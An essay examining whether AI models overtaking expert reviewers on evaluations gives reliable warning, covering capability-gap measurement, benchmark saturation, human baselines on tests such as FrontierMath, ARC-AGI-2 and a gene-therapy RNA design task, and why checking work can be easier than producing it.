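# Expert Reviewers and the Models That Overtake Them: Is a Shrinking Human Lead a Reliable Warning Sign?

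## What it means for a reviewer to be ahead of a model

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester gives the model a set of tasks and scores its output. AI companies run evaluations before they release a model, outside organisations run their own, and both rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many testers reuse. The standard for a good score has usually been human performance. Chip Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives two typical examples: a fraud-detection model counts as good if it matches professional fraud analysts, and a diagnostic model if its recommendations match those of experienced doctors.

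Expert review works while the reviewer is better at the task than the model. For a growing number of tasks, testers struggle to find such a reviewer. Some people treat that difficulty as a warning sign. Whether it is a reliable one depends on what "better" means and what the sign is supposed to warn of.

Experts can do three jobs in an evaluation. They can attempt the tasks, which sets the human baseline that models are measured against. They can read the model's output and judge it. Or they can write the questions in advance, along with an answer key. Huyen treats the key as a substitute for having the expert present, since analysts can label a batch of transactions as fraudulent or not once, and testers can then compare any number of models with those labels. A model can overtake the experts in one of these jobs while the experts in another still do theirs well.

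### One hard diagnosis, three jobs

Since 1923 the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published clinicopathological conferences, in which an invited physician reasons through a difficult case toward a diagnosis in front of colleagues. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, turns 304 of these cases into an interactive test. The player, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the case file reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. The player must eventually commit to a diagnosis.

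For the human baseline, 21 physicians from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 most recent cases. They averaged 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%. Microsoft's system, in which one model simulates a panel of five doctors, reached about 80%, and 85.5% in its most accurate setting. By 2025, then, the system was outscoring these doctors, but they were all generalists, worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and spent about twelve minutes on a case. In practice many of them would have referred such a patient to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues wonder whether the system should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital.

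Physicians were still good judges of the same cases. A model did the routine marking, using a five-point rubric that physicians had written, and in-house physicians checked it by marking 112 of the diagnoses themselves. The physicians and the model agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 on the human ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. There were only five disagreements, so the difference between the two figures means little. This kind of marking doesn't require solving the case, because the marker compares an answer with the published diagnosis.

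The quality of the reasoning has no published answer key, and experts' judgments of it are less reliable. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, gave five internists pairs of write-ups from 31 conferences, one by the journal's invited expert and one by an AI system named Dr. CaBot. The internists named the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials. Guessing would have gotten about 31 right, so they probably noticed a difference but misinterpreted it; one of them cited "Human speech patterns" in the AI's text and "AI speech patterns" in the physician's. They also rated the AI's write-ups higher on all four scales, from overall quality to citations. The AI's write-ups may have been better or only more persuasive, and ratings of this kind can't separate the two. Experts also have trouble with plain factual errors. In *Beyond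 Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written medical text, medical experts needed more research before they could decide in 12% of their judgments, and in some cases they saw an error only after reading someone else's comment on the passage.

An answer key remains available longest in this example, because the journal's cases have known diagnoses, but there is none for patients whom nobody has diagnosed. Buckley and colleagues also tested their system on 72 people whose doctors had referred them to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US government research programme for patients who remain undiagnosed after extensive work-up. Of these, 26 eventually received a diagnosis. The other 46 had only a suggested one, so the system's answer was marked correct if it agreed with the leading hypothesis of the network's physicians, which it did in 34 cases. If the system was right and the hypothesis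 wrong in any of the remaining 12, its answer was still marked wrong.

Keys also contain ordinary mistakes, which start to matter once models can be right where the key is wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a benchmark of medical score calculations whose faulty labels had made the best models look weaker than they were. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. When the corrected version was released in June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page gave the share with errors as 42%. The changelog of the old version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, mentions a public problem that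 was worded incorrectly, and several models had been correctly answering the question as printed.

As models improved, the people in these jobs changed. Testers used to hire crowd workers, members of the public who do small paid tasks through sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing*, an interview about evaluating models, the interviewer suggests that models already outperform an unselected crowd of that kind, and the interviewee agrees, with "some nuance". Spending has shifted to specialists. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors, financial consultants and osteopaths by the hour to train models, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of more than $130 each per day, according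 to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that its contractors also help write the tasks and rubrics Mercor uses to grade models, so the same firm sells expertise for both improving models and measuring how good they have become.

### The capability gap, and three things it is not

The capability gap is the expert's score minus the model's on the same task with the same budget. With E for the expert's score and M for the model's,

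G = E − M

G is positive while the expert is ahead and negative once the model is. Microsoft's diagnosis test gives a fairly clean reading, because it tracks spending on tests and visits. The physicians spent $2,963 per case for their 19.9%. One setting of the AI system spent $2,396 and scored 79.9%, which puts the gap at −60 points. (The physicians saw only the newest 56 cases and the AI figure covers all 304, but AI systems tended to do better on the newest ones, so −60 probably flatters the doctors.)

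Whether reviewers are ahead of a model depends on which people are compared with it, on what task, and under what budget. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on the research-level tier of the corrected FrontierMath. The same day, Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026), published in *Nature*, reported that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, and that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. Someone who read only the *Nature* article would have thought mathematicians comfortably ahead, while someone who read only Epoch AI's report might have wondered whether they were ahead at all. Both figures are now dated, but the choice of task still affects how large the human lead appears.

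**Judging accuracy**, unlike the gap, is how often a reviewer correctly picks the better of two outputs or correctly says whether an output is right. In Microsoft's test, the gap of −60 belongs to the 21 recruited physicians, but in-house physicians did the marking, so the test can't show how well a doctor who is 60 points behind would judge. Doing and judging are surely connected. As Huyen points out, most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's math, but few can spot one in a doctoral student's. We need experiments to find out how strong the connection is.

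**Saturation** is the state in which a test can no longer tell the best models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, add a second condition: the top models must also be close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If they are bunched together well below that, the benchmark has merely stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. To put a number on the bunching, Akhtar and colleagues take the best model's score s₁ and the fifth-best model's score s₅, and divide the difference by its standard error, the amount of wobble to expect from a finite set of questions:

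R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

The saturation index is then exp(−R²). It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the leaders differ by less than the noise. For m, the number of questions, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the true number so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. This choice strongly affects the index. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92%, the index is 0.86 with m = 20, which they label high, and 0.05 with m = 400, which they label low. In their own sensitivity check, switching to the full count barely alters the ranking of benchmarks by saturation, but only 18% of them stay in the same band. Their headline result, that nearly half of 60 benchmarks show saturation, therefore deserves less weight than the ranking.

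Akhtar and colleagues deliberately left humans out of that formula, since models can pass human level and still be easy to tell apart. On the diagnosis test, for example, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and o3 scored 78.6%, which are far apart but both above the best physician's score. Saturation does send testers back to the experts for harder questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they built Humanity's Last Exam because models had passed 90% on popular older tests.

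**The difference between two models** is the last quantity to distinguish from the gap, and errors in the answer key affect it least. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed much the same. A company can tolerate a flawed key if it only wants to know whether its new model beats its old one, but a flawed key is far more harmful to anyone measuring how close the model is to a mathematician.

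### Manheim's chess problem

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim asks us to imagine evaluating chess programs in 1970. Mac Hack VI plays decently and wins some tournaments but can't compete with grandmasters. The natural method is to have grandmasters grade moves, then check how often a program finds the best one. Manheim grants that this would have worked for decades, but says it would have stopped working by the late 1990s because the moves grandmasters chose were no longer always the ones that win. Ten years later, he thinks, human ratings would have been meaningless.

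Chess avoided the problem because programs can play each other. Those games show that programs took about a decade to pull far ahead of the best humans after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. A grandmaster playing against one couldn't necessarily have told whether it was slightly or vastly stronger.

A chess program that becomes better than the grandmasters grading it can lose points for improving, because they will mark a move wrong if they believe it is wrong. In Manheim's medical example, a model loses points for detecting cancer on scans where no human can see any. A year later, doctors can see cancer in some of those patients, but the model's score recovers only if somebody goes back to check, which Manheim thinks is unlikely. The problem is worse for treatment, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked mistaken to them, and nobody would ever learn how the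 patient would have done on it.

A model that answers every question correctly scores only as high as the answer key's accuracy. If the key is 90% accurate, the model scores 90%, and an expert who shares the key-writer's blind spots can score higher. The expert's measured lead over the model is then positive, although the true lead is negative. This seems to be the worst feature of the problem, because the error reassures people who use the measurement.

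Manheim doesn't claim that this happens everywhere. Mathematicians can check a proof, and accident counts show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. But he notes that the cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. He worries about work that has no contest, no proof and no recorded outcome.

### The warning argument

The argument that a shrinking human lead gives warning needs four premises.

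1. Testers can measure the capability gap.
2. A reviewer who is ahead of a model can tell whether it is improving, and a reviewer who is behind cannot.
3. Suitable experts become scarce before they run out, and the scarcity gives notice.
4. A closing gap goes with rising danger.

All four have some initial appeal. The idea that a shortage of qualified reviewers is a warning sign was circulating as a joke in September 2024, when the mathematician Terence Tao compared working with OpenAI's o1 to working with a mediocre graduate student. According to Huyen, people joked that if it already takes the brightest human minds to evaluate a model, nobody will be qualified to evaluate the next ones.

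But the scarcity of suitable humans depends on what testers ask for. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that reasoning benchmarks can no longer rely on text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in a few hours. It advises dropping at least one of these requirements. When Epoch AI's staff dropped "text only" and asked models which step of an IKEA manual first uses each part, the top models scored around 40%, on a task that seemed to take people well under half an hour. Suitable humans were not scarce for that test in May 2026. When a tester can't find an expert who is ahead of a model, the reason may be the model's ability or an outdated test format.

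People tend to conclude from these premises both that measurement is about to fail and that the model is dangerous. The first conclusion rests on the claim that a reviewer who has fallen behind can no longer judge, and it would hold equally for a model that wrote harmless poems. The second rests on the link between a closing gap and harm, and does not require that reviewers have lost the ability to judge. In diagnosis, the gap is deeply negative and parts of the measurement have serious problems, yet hardly anyone would call a system dangerous for recognising rare diseases. Conversely, a model that is still worse than every expert may be good enough to help a novice do damage.

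The connection between the two is weaker than either one. When measurement fails, testers lose evidence of both danger and safety. In his closing remark, Manheim says only that the failure should worry people "when superhuman capabilities are dangerous", and he does not specify which ones are.

### What would make the warning reliable

Suppose a company treats the gap as an alarm that goes off when G falls below a chosen level. The alarm is reliable if it misses few dangerous models, gives few false alarms, and leaves enough lead time between the warning and the event it warns of for someone to act.

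Setting the level higher makes the alarm go off earlier and miss less, but it also causes more false alarms. An alarm that is always on would miss nothing and be useless. The tests also need a separate score for each conclusion, because the same alarm on the same day might do rather well at warning that measurement will fail and badly at warning of a model that can cause serious harm.

The test that people most easily forget is lead time, which is whether a warning comes early enough to act on. If an expert is 40 points ahead and the lead shrinks by 10 points a quarter, an alarm set at 20 points goes off six months before the crossing point, when the model first matches the baseline. If better safeguards take nine months to build, the alarm is correct but three months too late. Real gaps shrink less smoothly because models arrive in discrete releases. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's Claude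 Mythos scored 80% on a test of keeping track of very long inputs, where earlier scores had been below 40%. If that test had a human baseline of 70%, the expert's lead would have gone from more than 30 points to −10 in a single release, with no model in between to set off an alarm.

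## How the gap between experts and a model is measured

An alarm based on the capability gap, G, requires a value for E, the expert's score. The warning argument's first premise is that testers can supply this value. They can usually supply several, and whether G is positive or negative often depends on which one they choose.

In one experiment in *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only how people viewed a set of pictures. They gave 100 people online questions from ten benchmarks for vision-language models, which accept both images and text. In the hardest condition, the picture appeared for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards, and people got 66.9% right. In the easiest, people read the question first, looked for as long as they liked, and got 81.0% right. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and 6 of those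 also beat the people who took their time. Whether the other seven were ahead of people depended only on the viewing conditions.

Human scores with unlimited viewing time aren't an upper limit on human performance either. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best, even though they chose between only two answers, fewer than in the original format. They couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. A model that scored 80% on V* would be about 19 points ahead of these participants but still about 19 points below the published human score.

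### Average, best and pooled scores

When several people attempt the same tasks, a tester can report their average score, the score of the best person, or a pooled score, which is the share of tasks that at least one of them solved. These always come in the same order:

average ≤ best ≤ pooled

The best individual score can't be lower than the average, and the pooled score can't be lower than the best, because the pool includes everything the best person solved. Testing more people of the same ability makes the average more precise without pushing it up or down, but the best and pooled scores can rise and never fall. A tester who uses either of those scores can therefore set a higher bar for the model just by testing more people.

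A math competition that Epoch AI ran in 2025 provides all three numbers. Epoch gathered about forty people at MIT, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, and split them into eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours to answer 23 FrontierMath questions. The teams could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI. Epoch compared their results with those of OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting, then the leading system on the benchmark.

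The model solved five questions, or 22%. The average team scored 19%, the best team 26%, and the eight teams together 35%. G is therefore −3, +4 or +13 points, depending on which human score is used. One question is worth 4.3 points, so the model's lead over the average team is less than one question, and Epoch AI calls the two roughly level.

Epoch AI thinks the average understates human performance, because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields the questions covered. It thinks the pooled score overstates it, because the humans got eight attempts at each question and the model got one. It estimates fair human performance on these questions at 20% to 30%. The model's 22% falls inside that range, so the competition doesn't show who was ahead.

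Epoch AI also wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, because no mathematician knows every field in FrontierMath, while models have been trained on a wide range of material from all of them. It picked seven questions that a bright undergraduate could attempt and sixteen that matched the participants' specialties. If breadth of knowledge counts as part of mathematical ability, the human scores overstate how well people compare with models. Epoch AI thought models were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark by that standard.

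To estimate a human baseline for the whole of FrontierMath, Epoch AI reweighted the results by difficulty, which gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the pool. With the same weights, o4-mini would be expected to score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it actually scored 19%. Since the adjustment nearly doubles the only score that can be checked, it probably shouldn't be relied on much for the human scores. Epoch AI also has doubts about the adjustment, but its final estimate of the human baseline was still 30% to 50%. Models have since scored far above that range, so the uncertainty no longer affects who is ahead on FrontierMath, but it would have affected any warning based on the gap in 2025.

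### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that maintains the benchmark, published a table of results at launch. The AI systems scored at most 4%, and the average human participant scored 60%. The table also gave a human panel 100%, but that isn't any one person's score.

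In *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the human panel's 100% score comes from the rule for choosing puzzles. The panel's 407 people worked through randomly assigned puzzles in 90-minute sessions. A puzzle remained eligible only if at least two of them solved at least one part of it within their first two attempts. (Most puzzles have only one part.) The panel was therefore bound to score 100% on the puzzles that were kept.

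A panel can score this high even if its members are mediocre. Suppose ten people try each puzzle, and each has an even chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than two succeed is

(1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1024 ≈ 1%

so ten people who would each score 50% alone form a panel that scores 99%, before anyone throws out a single puzzle. Real people tend to get stuck on the same puzzles, which lowers the figure, but discarding the failures brings it back up to 100%.

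Very hard puzzles can also pass by luck. The blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that at least two testers will happen to solve some puzzles that only one person in nine could solve. With nine testers, the chance of this is about 26% per puzzle.

The post also estimates how a typical participant did on the puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score models. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, a success rate of at most 53%. Chollet and colleagues report higher averages, 66% of all attempts and 75% when they aggregate by task. The post suggests that easier training puzzles may inflate the 75%.

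Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2. That is 10 points below the panel and at least 30 above the average participant, by ARC Prize's own figure. The choice of human baseline also changes when models catch up. They had drawn level with the 53% estimate by the time of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9%, but Fable 5.1 had still not reached the panel's score.

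The same row of the launch table gives a human panel score of 98% for the older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. According to the post, that score came from a single person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues deliberately made the new puzzles harder, but someone comparing 98% with 100% would conclude that they are slightly easier for people.

Pooled scores are useful for showing that a task isn't broken or impossible. *H-ARC* (2024) used one this way for ARC-AGI-1, where 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of about ten online participants. The number becomes misleading when it appears on a leaderboard beside a single model's score.

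ARC Prize has since changed its approach with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline used to be the second-best player on each level. On at least one level, whether a player had any chance of matching that could depend on a lucky early choice, so the foundation switched to the median player. Scores rose by only half a point, but a score of 100% now means matching typical play rather than nearly the best. The foundation still says that humans can solve 100% of the games under the two-solver rule. In its published data for 25 of the games, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

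### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

A comparison with "the average expert" still depends on who counts as an expert. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study by Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train and test models. Twelve licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, did four month-end closing tasks without AI and averaged about 37%. Barton calls them junior. The people who wrote the tasks had predicted 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one, so a model scoring between 37% and 55% would probably have beaten this group but trailed a mid-level one.

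OpenAI's o3 passed the average accountant's score of 37% in spring 2025. GPT-5 later reached about 69%, which was 32 points above that average but 21 points below the accountants' best attempts, which scored about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, so it leads on both comparisons. Mercor sells this kind of testing, and its tasks favour models in at least one respect. People who wanted to stump AI filled the tasks with small, hard-to-spot requirements that compound, and models are very good at patient file-searching. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask. With a lead this large, though, such choices would have to matter a great deal to put the accountants back in front on these tasks.

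When the gap is near zero, the number of experts tested matters a lot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its worked example has 15 imaginary experts who average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would look 8 points ahead, but the experts could truly be anywhere from 18 points behind to 2 points ahead, even if the model's score were exact. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of experts, so halving its width would take about 60 experts.

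Testers who use the gap as a warning need the most precision when it is close to zero. By then, if the third premise of the warning argument is right, suitable experts are already becoming scarce. With a baseline of four specialists, testers can detect a lead of 50 points but not a lead of five.

Pay affects how hard people try. ARC-AGI-2's participants got $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle they solved. They had 90 minutes and a supply of further puzzles, so they could earn the most by skipping difficult ones, according to the post on the benchmark's human baseline. The $5 reward may therefore have lowered scores on hard puzzles. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn unfamiliar games, instead paid college students extra for the highest scores. It reports results for the top one, top three and top five of the 21 to 30 players per game, a much tougher baseline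 than a typical student.

Time limits often favour the model. In Epoch AI's competition, o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Epoch AI thought the teams might have done substantially better with more than an afternoon, and it cites evidence from machine learning tasks that people keep improving after AI systems have levelled off. A two-hour test could therefore show a model ahead of an expert who would beat it given two weeks.

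The gap means something different when the human participants can use AI. Most of these baselines forbid it. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares models with AI researchers at choosing experiments, did not let the researchers use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but gave both sides the same coding agent to run the experiments. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, let its human participants use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. The AI system, also running on Opus 4.8, did worse than the better of the two on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead.

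A baseline of experts using AI assistants is realistic, since engineers do work with such assistants. But an expert who has access to the model can, at worst, submit the model's own work. A positive gap then shows only that the expert still adds something, not that they would beat the model without its help. A company could truthfully report that experts were ahead of its model when those experts had used the model to get there. The unassisted score is the more natural choice for the warning argument, because the worry is about reviewers who can no longer work out the answer themselves. Unassisted experts may be hard to find, though, if specialists get used to working with AI.

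### Dyno's RNA design task

Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has one of the most carefully built human baselines. Since 2018 it has given the same task to 57 people whom Anthropic describes as coming from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic uses the task as an early indicator for its threshold on novel biological weapons. In the system card that reports Fable 5.1's puzzle score, Anthropic describes the human baseline more fully than most developers do.

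Participants receive a set of RNA sequences, each with a number that reflects a laboratory measurement, but they aren't told what was measured. They have to find the pattern, use it to predict the numbers for a second set of sequences, and then invent new sequences that should score as high as possible. The sequences are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

The **prediction score** is a Spearman correlation. The grader ranks the test sequences by their predicted values, ranks them again by their true values, and compares the two rankings. If there are no ties,

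ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of sequences and d is the difference between a sequence's two ranks. A perfect ordering gives 1 and an unrelated one gives about 0. Only the order counts, so a participant whose predictions are all too high loses nothing.

The **design score** is the true value of the best sequence the participant proposes, so one excellent design among many poor ones is enough for a high score. Anthropic has found that the median design, and predictions for the top 5% of sequences, distinguish recent models better, and it now reports those too. It still applies its formal benchmarks to the original two scores because they match how Dyno evaluated and rewarded people.

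A model passes the first of the two benchmarks if its average run beats the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the second if its average run beats the top participant. Of the 57 participants, about 14 score above the 75th percentile and five or six above the 90th.

Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, attempted the task eight times. On design, Anthropic reports that it passed the 75th percentile of human participants but no higher mark. On prediction it passed the 90th percentile, and one run beat the top human. Anthropic doesn't report an average above the top participant on either score. It concludes that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers", which seems fair for prediction but somewhat generous for design.

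Again, whether humans are ahead depends on the comparison. On prediction, the model beats the 90th-percentile participant. The top participant loses to the model's best run but apparently still beats its average run. Using the best run gives the model eight tries against what was presumably one try per person. Epoch AI objected to the same advantage when its human teams had it.

The human participants and the models worked under roughly equal limits. Dyno told people to spend no more than two to three hours, and the models had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens of text. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every metric in this longer version. The human participants had no such reports, so Anthropic doesn't compare their results with this version, and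 the expert's score under those conditions is unknown.

The pool of participants has grown since 2018, so it also includes people who took the test in different years. The software available for this work has improved a lot in that time, and Anthropic doesn't mention in its account of the task whether recent participants could use AI. It calls them "human candidates" at one point, which suggests that Dyno was hiring. Job applicants have good reason to try hard, but the top score of 57 covers only people who took the test, and a leading specialist who is happy in a university post may never have done so.

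### Who picks the experts

The same system card uses different standards for other tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the average of the experts who took it, which was 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. A task about predicting which virus shells will assemble correctly has no human baseline, so the model has to beat an existing protein-prediction program instead. Anthropic states these standards openly, but it also chose them, and a warning tied to the average expert will come well before one tied to the best of 57.

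A developer can benefit from comparing its model with either a weak or a strong group of experts. A weak group makes the model look more impressive in advertising, while a strong group makes it easier to support a safety claim that the model is still below expert level. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated or badly equipped group produces an artificially low baseline, which makes the risk look too high. A company that wants to keep releasing models is tempted to raise the baseline instead. It can do so without falsifying anything, by comparing its model with the best person or a pool of people, or by giving people more time.

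A model report can also omit expert scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see improvement but couldn't tell how close the model was to an expert. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

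One of those comparisons is skewed in the model's favor. On the virology test, the human experts had to identify every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier format and 44% on the harder one, though the two versions also had slightly different questions. Outsiders who try to fill in a missing human baseline have to use whatever scores exist, and those often come from a different test.

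These problems are widespread. In *Position*, a paper that calls for better human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 existing ones. They drew on research on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which studies when a test score supports the claim that people make with it, to build a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines. They then turned the framework into a checklist and applied it to each study. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, although claims of "super-human" performance are common. McCaslin and colleagues draw on this work for several faults, including samples too small to give a stable average, recruitment that biases the sample, and tests that researchers shorten for people to save money.

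Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers that introduce vision benchmarks and found that 51.5% contain no human baseline. Another 27.7% give a human score without the number of participants, so at most about a fifth report both. One paper states a time limit, and one gives the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the papers. Reporting is also incomplete when experts judge output. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of studies in which people rate long AI-written texts, found that 23% omitted the number of raters and that none had calculated in advance how many they needed.

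For outsiders to check a claimed gap, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report:

- how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the tester recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any difference between the human and AI versions of the test
- the time allowed and the time people actually spent, the tools they could use, and what they earned for doing well

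Even with all of this, the developer can still choose between the participants' average score and their maximum. Publishing each participant's result on each task would remove most of that freedom, because anyone could then compute the average, the best score, any percentile and the pooled score. Epoch AI published a spreadsheet of its competition results, and ARC Prize has released its human testing data for ARC-AGI-2. For dangerous biology, where the questions themselves may be sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the withheld details to an independent third party, which would vouch for them in the developer's report.

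The standard by McCaslin and colleagues accepts two main reasons for having no human baseline. Collecting one may be infeasible, for instance because of cost or the law, or people's scores may be uninformative, for instance because earlier models already score far above the experts. A developer must then explain the omission and offer another point of comparison, and the easiest to find is usually another model. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet effect. If each new model only has to look similar to the one before it, the level of ability that counts as acceptable rises with every release, and models can reach a dangerous level without any of them standing out.

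## Whether a reviewer must outperform a model to judge it

A developer that compares its newest model only with the previous one still needs someone who can tell which did better. The warning argument's second premise is that reviewers can tell whether a model is improving while they outperform it, but not once it outperforms them. Both parts of this premise are too strong, because people can often confirm work they could never have produced, and some reviewers who outperform a model still make its answers worse.

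### Checking can be easier than finding

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point (x, y, z) to another point by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures, roughly, how much the map stretches space near a point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture was that the map can then be undone as a whole, so no two points land in the same place.

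The counterexample has three formulas:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check the counterexample by computing the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and then evaluating the map at two points. At (0, 0, −1/4) most terms vanish, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy = −3/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give 0. The map sends both points to the same output, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in higher ones too.

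In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map looked much harder. By his count, 1,299 equations had to hold at once, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients, so he thought a brute-force search very unlikely to succeed. The announcement fitted into what Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* calls a tiny social media post. On the same day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software. A good undergraduate can check the map, although mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without finding one.

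A claimed proof of the two-dimensional case of the same conjecture was far harder to check. In November 2004 Mel Hochster, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, announced that Carolyn Dean had proved this case. He knew of at least five published proofs that had turned out to be wrong, and he had spent about a hundred hours going through every detail of hers. "It is correct," he wrote in a message that Agol forwarded to an internet newsgroup (*lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, 2004). Tao lists the two-dimensional case as still open in 2026, so the proof evidently failed.

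Anyone can test a counterexample to a conjecture, because it is a single object. A proof of the conjecture has to rule out every possible counterexample, and one wrong step among hundreds invalidates it. Computer security has the same asymmetry. A reviewer can see whether an attack gets into the machine, but has to trust someone's search to accept that a program has no holes. In mathematics, software that checks proofs line by line can do much of this checking for the reviewer, but few other fields have anything comparable.

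### What makes work hard to check

Hochster's problem was length, but an error can also go unnoticed in a very short output if it looks plausible. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, a working paper from Singapore Management University, describe an AI-written report on electricity demand that was meant to give the average absolute error of a forecast over 56 half-hour records. The last calculation in the model's notebook had produced −99.36, which is obviously wrong because an average of absolute values can't be negative. The report instead gave 35.77 megawatts, which looks plausible, but the records give 40.34. An expert on electricity markets would be no better than a clerk with a spreadsheet at catching the error in the report, since both would have to go back to the data.

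Some results arrive too late to help reviewers judge a model. Finding out whether a treatment plan or an investment strategy worked may take years, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

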